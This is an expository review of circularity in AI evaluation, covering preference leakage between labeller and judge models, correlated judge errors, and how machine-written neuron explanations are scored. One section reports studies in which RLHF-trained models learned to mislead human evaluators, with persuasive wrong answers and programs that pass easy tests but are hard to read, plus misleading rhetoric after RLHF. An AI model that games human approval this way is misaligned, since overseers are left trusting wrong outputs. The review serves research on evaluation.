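Suppose a labeller always picks the answer with bullet points when only one answer in a pair has them. The student trained on its labels uses bullets in 90% of its answers, while the SFT baseline uses them in 20%. So only the student's answer has bullets on 72% of prompts, and only the baseline's does on 2%. A judge that has the same preference and splits evenly on the remaining 26% gives the student a win rate of 85%.

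The judge would give the student an 85% win rate whatever people thought of bullets. If people didn't care about them, the student's win rate with people would be 50%. If they preferred the plain answer 60% of the time, it would be 43%. The likelihood ratio that the judge's result provides for agreement with people is therefore 1. A control student trained on coin flips wouldn't expose the problem, because it wouldn't learn to use bullets and the comparison would correctly show that the gain comes from the labels.

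An evaluation is *circular* to the extent that it rewards the labeller's preferences in this way. From most to least direct, the evaluator may be:

1. the labeller itself, as when GPT-4 both labelled and judged in Sharma and colleagues' experiments;
2. a related model, as when Devanathan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge students trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels (their small human check leaned the same way but was inconclusive);
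3. an unrelated model that tends to make the same mistakes as the labeller;
4. people, if the labeller or reward model learned from human preferences and picked up human weaknesses along the way.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured what happens when the evaluator is the model that supplied the training data, or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. Each of the three large models then judged the students against each other on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

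If a judge has no special liking for its own student, it should give that student about the same win rate as another judge does. Write WR(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and AVG(i, j) for the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). The *preference leakage score* for models i and j is

½ · { [WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] / AVG(j, i) }

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's 55.1% of the time. Gemini judged the same answers and preferred its own student 63.2% of the time and GPT-4o's 36.8%, so the two judges picked different winners. Averaged across both judges, the win rates are 45.95% for GPT-4o's student and 54.05% for Gemini's. Each judge rated its own student 9.15 points above that student's average, so the score is ½ · (9.15/45.95 + 9.15/54.05), or 18.4%. When the students are about evenly matched, as here,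 the score is close to the difference between the two judges' win rates for the same student, in this case 18.3 points.

For this pair of models, with Mistral 7B as the student, the leakage score averaged 23.6% over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
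|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer had itself trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5) | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most troubling for anyone trying to avoid circularity by checking model names. In both, the judge's habits passed through an intermediate model to the student with little loss. Developers often don't disclose which models' text they trained on.

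Much of the effect seems to come from style. In a separate experiment with a newer Gemini judge, the GPT and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style. When asked, the judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, though a small trained classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time. A judge can therefore favour its student's answers even when it cannot reliably identify them.

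In all these experiments the student copied whole answers. Preference labels carry less of the labeller's style, because the labeller only chooses between answers. When Li and colleagues trained students with DPO on preferences from GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 5.2%, so preference leakage is a much smaller problem for the kind of labels Lee and colleagues used. The figure is uncertain, since rewording the judges' prompt changed one of the fine-tuning scores from 28.7% to 38.7%. But a 5-point disagreement between judges would still exceed the 3-point gap in human win rate between Lee and colleagues' large and small labellers.

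Validating a judge on other models doesn't rule this out. Arena-Hard's ranking had a 0.967 correlation with a ranking based on human votes, yet leakage for GPT-4o and Gemini was higher on Arena-Hard (28.7%) than on AlpacaEval. A judge can rank a wide range of models correctly and still be unreliable when comparing two closely matched students, one of which has learned the judge's style.

### A leakage score near zero

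The average leakage score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. On these benchmarks, neither judge favoured its own student noticeably more than the other judge did, in contrast to the results for GPT-4o and Gemini.

A near-zero leakage score doesn't rule out a bias that the two judges share. Suppose people would split evenly between the two students, but both judges prefer GPT-4o's student 65% of the time because they favour its confident tone. The leakage score is zero, yet both judges overstate that student's win rate by 15 points. A team that replaced GPT-4o with Llama as a check would see the same 65% and take it as confirmation. The score is zero here because the judges have similar preferences, and that is when changing the judge is least useful.

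Shared preferences can't be the full explanation, however. Llama's leakage score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also close to zero (−3.5% and 0.9%), but the scores between GPT-4o and Claude were 10.4% and 11.7%. If Llama had the same preferences as both of them, GPT-4o and Claude would have agreed with each other too. More likely, two judges can agree about the differences between one pair of students and disagree about the differences between another.

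A high score also shows only that two judges differ, not which one is closer to human judgment. To find out, Li and colleagues had three annotators compare answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Compared with the annotators, Gemini favoured its own student most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. With only 100 questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so the order is tentative.

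### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge may prefer its own answers because it is biased or because they are better. *Self-preference* is only the part of this preference that quality doesn't explain. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines it as the excess probability that a judge favours its own poor answer over a similarly poor one from another model. Without this comparison, a judge's errors on hard questions can be mistaken for self-preference.

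*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing a judge's scores for its own model family with its scores for other families is a misleading measure of bias. Judges from four open model families compared answers from the same four families, though no judge saw its own output. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers an average score of 0.620, where 1 is a win and 0.5 a tie, and gave the other families' answers 0.460, which suggests a bias of 0.160. But the other judges gave Qwen answers 0.544, so the Qwen judge's extra support was 0.076. The Yi judge gave its own family the same extra support, scoring Yi answers 0.497 when the other judges gave them 0.421. It appeared to have no bias because it scored the other families' answers about as highly as Yi's.

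Averaged over the four families, judges gave 6.7 points more support to answers from their own family than other judges gave to the same answers. On the items where two annotators agreed, controlling for blind human verdicts didn't reduce the effect. Text from their own family was also more predictable to judges, and controlling for this shrank the family effect by 61%. This would also help explain leakage if training on a model's answers makes a student's text more predictable to that model.

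*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no positive self-preference after controlling for quality and leaving out two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw preference for its own selections, but nearly every other judge also rated those selections among the best.

The leakage score controls for differences in student quality by comparing two judges' verdicts on the same students. If one student is better, both judges should favour it, so its quality should not create a difference between their verdicts.

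### Unrelated models that make the same mistakes

A judge from another company is outside the labeller's model family but may still share its mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It works like Cohen's kappa, except that the expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if they erred independently.

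If two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly, then by chance they would both be right on 36%. They would both be wrong on 16% and pick the same wrong option on a third of those, or about 5% of all questions, so they should agree on 41%. If they actually agree on 70%, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or 0.49. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so it also accounts for cases where they nearly pick the same one.

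Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble a capable judge and also deserve high marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, and still significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

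The likely mechanism is that a judge without an answer key compares an answer with what it believes, so it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern on other benchmarks, where judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider. Goel and colleagues' evidence is correlational, because nobody has a way to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing the model's ability.

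They also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) fits that trend with more recent models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. They were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Across a wider set of six strong judges, errors were about as correlated between models from different providers (0.42) as between models from the same provider (0.40).

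To see what this does to an evaluation, take a labeller and a judge that each err on a share p of pairs, with an error correlation of ρ. When the labeller is wrong, the judge is wrong too with probability

p + ρ(1 − p)

With an error rate p of 0.08 and an error correlation ρ of 0.56, the judge would repeat 60% of the labeller's mistakes, compared with 8% if its errors were independent. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the same three models matched the reference labels only 71% of the time and their errors correlated at 0.60, so a judge would agree with the labeller in 72% of the cases where the labeller differs from the reference.

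Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. If 4% of the references were wrong, and each judge independently erred on 4% of pairs, the judges' apparent error correlation would still be 0.46. Such mistakes could explain much of the result on RewardBench, where the judges seldom erred, but much less of the result on the safety pairs.

The evidence is strongest where many people labelled each item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine judges from seven model families with the majority verdict of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine judges disagreed with the majority, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average error correlation was 0.39, which leaves the nine judges with about as much information as

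9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. Adding judges hardly helps, because with this correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6.

The shared errors also extend beyond ordinary language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of judge and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than either did with the human labels. Weaker models offer some independence. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of strong and small open-weight judges barely correlated (0.07), but the small judges were right on only 66% of pairs.

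### A test with an unrelated judge

An unrelated evaluator can still rate a student trained on machine labels below one trained on human labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet to evaluate students trained on GPT-4o's labels because they were worried about self-preference. In Claude's judgments, the student trained on GPT-4o's labels nearly matched the one trained on human labels in summarization but trailed it by 6.5 points in dialogue.

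The dialogue result is more informative than a tie would have been. If Claude shared GPT-4o's preferences, it should have favoured GPT-4o's student, but that student lost. The leakage scores of 10–12% between GPT-4o and Claude also suggest that their preferences differ enough for Claude to be a useful check.

But the human labels in this comparison were not exactly what people chose. Xu and colleagues considered the original labels noisy, so they trained a reward model on them and then reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They also trained students on the original labels:

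| Source of the labels | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People, as originally recorded | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| People, after a reward model's reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |

GPT-4o's labels did 1.8 points worse than people's actual choices on dialogue and 0.2 points worse on summaries. With about 4,000 test prompts, the standard error of such a difference is around 1.1 points, so neither gap is clearly real. Most of the 6.5-point deficit on dialogue appeared only after a model edited the human labels.

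Xu and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the reversals corrected more mistakes than they introduced. They may be right, since a reward model averages over many people's choices and can smooth out individual mistakes. The edited labels may instead have become more consistent in a way that Claude happens to favour. Xu and colleagues also measured GPT-4o's accuracy against the edited labels, so its 74.7% on dialogue isn't a rate of agreement with the people who labelled the data.

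### Whether human evaluators end the circle

Replacing a model judge with human evaluators removes the model's bias towards text that is predictable to it, but not the biases that people and models share. People often approve answers that are confident, long or flattering, and a labeller trained on human preferences may have learned to do the same. A student trained on that labeller's judgments can then win human approval by exploiting the same biases.

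Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to show this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one student to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 points, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. People also accepted more of the wrong outputs. When the reward model was trained on ratings of such arguments, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

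The programming experiment shows this circularity clearly. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked programs by running two or three simple tests, so Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded the student for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), so by the usual standard it was an excellent substitute for a human labeller. The student trained on it learned to write programs that passed simple tests and were harder to read, and the rate at which people accepted wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points.

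Later work has weakened the evidence from the story questions. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. Neither model could learn much about which answers were correct, so the student could improve its score only by being persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer student model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

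In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers argue that the limits were realistic because many developers shorten long inputs, and people with little time can't check a long document either. That is a fair reason to withhold the story from the reward model, but a weaker reason to withhold most of it from the student, because a developer would normally want the student to be able to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. They reran only one of the three experiments, without human evaluators, and would be somewhat surprised if similar but milder cuts explained most of the programming result.

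*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar divergence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating for satisfaction, but in a set of marketplace conversations the model used empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements more often than before.

How informative a human win rate is therefore depends on what evaluators can check in the time they have. If they can't check an answer, their approval may match the labels but not the judgment they would reach after careful reading. Lee and colleagues' evaluators were better able to check, because a Reddit post is short enough to read alongside its summaries. But they tended to prefer longer summaries, and a labeller with the same tendency could have produced a student whose summaries they favoured for their length.

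## Machine-written explanations scored by prediction and checked by people

Automated interpretability has its own version of the argument from transfer. Researchers check a machine-written description of part of a network by having a second model, the *scorer*, use it to predict when that part will be active. The scorer corresponds to the student, and the accuracy of its predictions, the *explanation score*, corresponds to the downstream score. The argument treats a high explanation score as evidence that a person would also judge the description to be right.

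The argument's last premise, that success is measured by human judgment, does not hold here, because researchers compare the predictions with the network's recorded activity. One advantage is that an evaluator's taste cannot change what the network did. But someone who reads the explanation "references to legal contracts" may expect the network to respond to different texts than the scorer expects, so researchers need separate checks with people to connect the score to human judgment.

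### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neuron outputs one number, its *activation*, for each word or word fragment (*token*) that the network reads. Some neurons have an obvious theme, but many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share them. Researchers therefore also study features that combine many neurons, hoping that each feature stands for one concept.

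A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that finds such features. It turns the activity at one layer into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and learns to rebuild the original activity from that list. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used sparse autoencoders with 131,072 features each, of which about 64 or 128 are active on each token. The features come without names, so a person or a model has to describe them.

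### Explain, simulate and compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern for later work. At OpenAI, they used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps:

1. The researchers run 50,000 passages through GPT-2 and find the 20 on which the neuron is most active. GPT-4 reads these with their activations and writes a short explanation.
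2. GPT-4, now acting as a *simulator*, receives the explanation and other passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the *simulation score*, and 1 is perfect.

In an invented example, the explanation is "references to legal contracts". The real procedure covers every token, but one word from each snippet is enough to show how the score works:

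| Snippet | Actual activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant signed the **lease** | 9 | 8 |
| Under the terms of the **agreement** | 8 | 9 |
| The **warranty** covers all parts | 6 | 6 |
| Both countries ratified the **treaty** | 7 | 1 |
| Your muscles **contract** in the cold | 0 | 0 |
| She forgot to feed the **cat** | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.81, even though the simulator was badly wrong about "treaty". A better explanation might have been "binding agreements".

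The score depends on which passages are used, because most neurons are inactive most of the time and a random sample may contain almost nothing to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mix of random and high-activation passages. Even on this mix, the average score for neurons in one middle layer was only 0.147. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI acknowledges that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

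An explanation may score low because it is wrong, because the simulator misapplied it, or because the neuron does something that no short phrase could describe. Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that such scores make it hard to separate how interpretable a feature is from how well the explainer and scorer performed.

### Detection and fuzzing

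Predicting a number for every token is expensive. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features at about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two scores that need less compute, both based on yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, the scorer is given the description and a whole snippet and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the snippet. In the contracts example, it would probably answer yes to the first three snippets and no to the rest, and be right in five of six cases. In *fuzzing*, some words in the snippet are marked, and the scorer predicts whether those words activate the feature. If "tenant" is marked instead of "lease", the correct answer is no. Fuzzing can therefore catch a description that gets the topic right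 but misidentifies the words that activate the feature.

Researchers often summarise detection with an *F1 score*. *Precision* is the share of yes answers that are correct, here 3 out of 3. *Recall* is the share of active snippets that the scorer finds, here 3 out of 4. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.86

An F1 score means little without the proportion of active snippets. Lasy and colleagues point out that always answering yes scores 0.67 when half the snippets are active, but only 0.26 when 15% are. A score of 0.6 would therefore be worse than always answering yes on the first test and far better on the second.

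### Whether people match texts to descriptions as the scorer does

A high score at least means that a person could have made similar predictions, if people and the scorer apply descriptions the same way. Two studies directly tested whether they do.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, the judge they used to score descriptions of how a feature affects a model's output. They amplified the feature and, separately, two random ones, and collected the text the model wrote each time. The judge had to pick the set of texts that matched the description. Three graduate students did the same task for 100 features. The judge passed the alternative annotator test against all three, with an allowance of 0.15.

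Lasy and colleagues compared a detection scorer's judgments with people's. The descriptions being scored were of *experts*, parts of a network that each process only some of the tokens. A router chooses the experts for each token, and a description says which tokens go to a given expert. Two people and the scorer, GPT-5.6 Luna, each judged whether 150 marked passages matched a description. The two people agreed with each other on 81% of passages (κ = 0.49), and people agreed with the scorer on 86% (κ = 0.60). The uncertainties are 7 and 5 points, respectively, so the scorer wasn't clearly more consistent than a person, but there is no sign that it was worse. All the passages came from 25 experts in one layer of one model.

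Both results validate the scorer but not the descriptions. In one version of Lasy and colleagues' method, the descriptions had an average precision of 0.47 and an average recall of 0.64. So, on average, more than half of the passages that the scorer matched to an expert's description had not gone to that expert. A person who agreed with the scorer on every passage would have made the same wrong predictions.

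### People in the scorer's place

A stronger check is to have people make the predictions and compare them with the network's activity. Most earlier human studies instead showed raters the inputs that activated a neuron most and asked whether the description fitted. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, note that this method measures only recall. If a neuron responds to dogs, the description "animals" fits all of its top images, even though the neuron is inactive on cats and horses.

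In the final version of that study, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers selected the images that contained whatever a neuron's description named. The researchers then estimated the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activation over the whole dataset, including images that activated it weakly or not at all. They evaluated five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two vision models, and three people rated each of 180 images per description.

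Labelling every image would have cost about $600 per description. To avoid this, they used SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, to pick the images likely to be most informative, then reweighted the answers to correct for the selection. They also combined the human answers with SigLIP's own guesses in one version of the analysis. Averaged over the two vision models, the correlations were:

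| Explanation method | SigLIP alone | People and SigLIP | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.269 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.188 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.161 | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.145 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| DnD | 0.129 | 0.104 | 0.085 |

The first two columns rank the methods in the same order, but this is weaker support for automatic scoring than it appears because SigLIP contributed to both columns. The version of Linear Explanations in the table also used SigLIP to choose its descriptions. This is the same circularity that arises when a judge evaluates a student trained on the judge's own labels. When people alone do the scoring, Linear Explanations is still first, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks from 0.067 to 0.016 and is not statistically significant for either vision model. DnD moves from last place to third.

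All of these correlations are low, partly because of rater error. In a pilot with clear concepts such as "lizard", crowdworkers' answers differed from the dataset's labels about 13% of the time. When a concept is rare, that error rate produces far more false positives than correct matches. If 10 images in 10,000 show a lizard, raters would mark about 9 of them, along with about 1,300 images that don't. In the same pilot, scoring with SigLIP alone was about as accurate as collecting 800 human ratings per description, where one rating is one person's answer on one image. So when crowdworkers and an automatic scorer disagree about a description, the crowdworkers aren't necessarily right.

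MAIA and DnD, the two methods that use large language models to write descriptions, did no better than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because both methods focus on the inputs with the highest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific.

### Whether people prefer the descriptions that score higher

A model could write explanations that help another copy of itself predict activations but make little sense to people. To check for this, Bills and colleagues had contractors evaluate explanations, and Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the higher-scoring ones. This is some evidence that the scores don't depend on a code that only the model understands, but weaker evidence that the explanations are right, because people can prefer the better of two bad explanations.

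Gur-Arieh and colleagues had six graduate students rate how well descriptions of 100 features from a small Gemma model captured what activated each feature and how the feature affected the output. As with the automatic scores, descriptions based on activating text better captured what activated the feature, descriptions based on the words a feature promotes better captured its effect on the output, and descriptions that combined the two kinds of information did best on both measures.

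The one discrepancy was that descriptions based on promoted words did slightly worse with the students on the second question than the automatic scores had suggested. Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of noticing subtle changes across many texts, and point out that the judge had outperformed the annotators in their other test. That may be correct, but if the students' ratings count as confirmation when they match the automatic scores and as human error when they don't, they are a weak test of those scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also acknowledge a possible bias on the first question, since the students compared descriptions with the same texts that one of the methods had used to write its descriptions.

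This comparison concerns the average quality of three methods. A score could rank the methods correctly and still be a poor guide to whether any particular description is correct, just as a judge can rank systems well but get many individual verdicts wrong.

### Whether people would write the same description

There is less evidence on whether a person would have written the same description. EleutherAI reports that model-written explanations are similar to human-written ones. Bills and colleagues had contractors write explanations as well as evaluate them, and OpenAI says in its summary that GPT-4's were worse than the human ones.

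Atkinson and Feucht describe two other methods whose explanations compared better with those written by people. SASC, which used GPT-3, produced explanations of features in the language model BERT that scored higher than human explanations. MAIA's developers built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew, and human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people.

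Comparing an explanation with a known correct answer tests it more directly than measuring preference or similarity. SASC recovered the correct description for 88% of a set of artificial text detectors, and for about 67% when its developers added a lot of noise or restricted the texts it could use. The texts came from the same dataset as the correct descriptions, which Atkinson and Feucht suspect made the task easier.

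For real neurons, similar wording in a person's and a model's descriptions doesn't prove that either is correct. If a neuron responds to leases, agreements, warranties and treaties, but the person and the model see only examples of the first three, both may write "legal contracts" and miss the treaties.

### Errors in the highest-scoring explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of Bills and colleagues' best explanations, sampled from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted the explanation, and recorded whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the explanation covered them. They checked these test sentences by hand and found that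 more than 95% were valid.

Precision was 0.64, so the neuron didn't activate on more than a third of the text that fitted its explanation. Recall was 0.50, so the explanation didn't cover half of the text that activated the neuron. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

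The average F1 score was 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired the explanations with random neurons, the average was zero, so the explanations did contain information about their neurons. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero, so an explanation that was right about a neuron's strongest responses could still lose points on weak ones.

Huang and colleagues explain how the simulation score can miss such errors. Suppose an explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron responds only to "2000". The score is based on ten passages, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The mistake can show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%, so the explanation will nearly always get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues' test catches the mistake because it deliberately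 includes sentences with "2001".

Among the 300 explanations, the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. All 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation usually weakens when the range is that narrow, so this result doesn't show that the simulation score is useless in general. But above 0.8, a higher score is no reason to trust an explanation more.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their explanations implied. GPT-2 can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If a neuron carries information about years, replacing its activation with the one it has for a different year should change the answer. They found no evidence that the neurons had this effect. This may be because information is spread over many neurons. When they trained a simple classifier on the 16 neurons whose explanations best matched a concept, its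 F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons.

### How far pipeline choices move the scores

An explanation score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the network. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much. For about 250 features per experiment, they changed one part of the procedure at a time and recalculated the scores. They then computed an *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score, and near 0 if the scores reshuffle completely. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M, then for the larger Apertus-8B:

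| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Body of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |

In the first row, rephrasing an explanation hardly changes its simulation and detection scores. This is encouraging because it suggests that those scores depend on the explanation's meaning. Fuzzing fails even this basic test, since its scores do change with rephrasing.

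The last row is the most worrying, because the draw is random. With simulation or detection, the ten best-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as random picks would. The effect of changing the body of text is harder to interpret, since a feature may really behave differently in computer code than in encyclopaedia articles. But scores were also unstable between two similar collections of general web text.

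Averages were much steadier, with the mean detection score on Pythia staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. This may help explain why automatic scores often match people's judgments of which method is better but are little help in deciding which single explanation to trust. Even so, the type of sparse autoencoder accounted for less of the variation than the pipeline choices did.

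The instability limits how closely a feature's score can track human judgment. If a score's errors are independent of everything else, its correlation with any fixed human rating can't exceed the square root of its reliability. For detection scores from a single draw, that ceiling is about 0.42 on Pythia and 0.27 on Apertus, even if the scorer reads descriptions as people do. Averaging over several draws would raise the ceiling. By the standard formula for averaged measurements, a reliability of 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues class as good, would take about 14 draws per feature on Pythia and 39 on Apertus.

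## Explanations that help a predictor without being right

Even a perfectly reliable explanation score would measure only how much an explanation helps a predictor. An explanation can be false and still help if the predictor has learned how to use it. A true explanation can also get credit for predictions that would have been right without it. How much a high score counts as evidence that an explanation is true therefore depends on what else the predictor could have relied on.

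### Explanations that the student sees only in training

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) assessed explanations using the idea behind the argument from transfer. They trained student models to imitate a teacher model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each explanation highlighted the tenth of a review's words that some method rated most important to the teacher's verdict. The students saw these highlights during training but not during the test, when they had to predict the teacher's verdicts on new reviews.

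Withholding the highlights during the test matters because they can encode the teacher's verdict. Suppose a method highlights the first tenth of every positive review and the second tenth of every negative one. A student that saw these highlights in the test could match the teacher every time from their position alone. If the test reviews have no highlights, the student can't use this code and can benefit only from what it has learned about the teacher.

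The students used the highlights in different ways. One, based on the language model BERT, learned to pay more attention to the highlighted words. Another, an older type of network called an LSTM, learned to predict the highlights as a second task. The table shows how often each matched the teacher:

| Words highlighted in training | BERT student, 2,000 reviews | LSTM student, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
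| None | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| Random words | 92.4% | 75.8% |
| Position code | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| LIME (tests the teacher on altered reviews) | 92.6% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients (measures the verdict's sensitivity to each word) | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention (uses the teacher's own weighting of words) | 95.2% | 78.1% |

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial explanations can't score well on their test. That holds for the BERT student, which did worse with the position code than with no highlights. But random highlights raised the LSTM student's accuracy by 4.7 points and the position code by 6.3, nearly as much as the real explanations. Some of this may be noise, since these gains shrank to 1.3 and 0.6 points with 8,000 reviews. Even so, a study that compared real highlights only with no highlights could have attributed a gain to their content that random highlights also produce.

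Two explanation methods can also help a student about equally while highlighting mostly different words. With 2,000 reviews, integrated gradients and another method, DeepLIFT, produced BERT students that matched the teacher 93.6% and 93.4% of the time. Only 23% of the words they highlighted were the same, compared with 10% expected by chance, so a person who agreed with one method about which words mattered would mostly have disagreed with the other.

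The researchers also ran the test on thirty crowdworkers, who studied 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the teacher's verdicts on 20 without them. Workers who had seen attention highlights were right 69% of the time, compared with 68% for LIME highlights and 75% for random ones. None of the differences was significant, so the experiment doesn't show that random highlights are better. It also provides no evidence that the explanations that help a model most help people too.

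### Explanations that give away the answer

When a predictor can read the explanation during the test, researchers need another way to handle explanations that leak the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied written explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions. One question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the explanation is that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A reader can pick "exhaustion" from this explanation without seeing the question.

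They had a model, the simulator, predict each answer three times: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation is *leaking* if the simulator gets the answer from the explanation alone. Its effect is 1 if the simulator needed it to be right, −1 if the simulator was right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted score is then

LAS = ½ · (average effect of leaking explanations + average effect of non-leaking ones)

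Here is the calculation for six invented answers:

| Answer | Right from explanation alone (leaking) | Right from question alone | Right from both | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | −1 |
| 6 | No | No | No | 0 |

The explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from three in six to four in six, but the adjusted score is zero because their average effect is 0.5 for the four leaking explanations and −0.5 for the other two.

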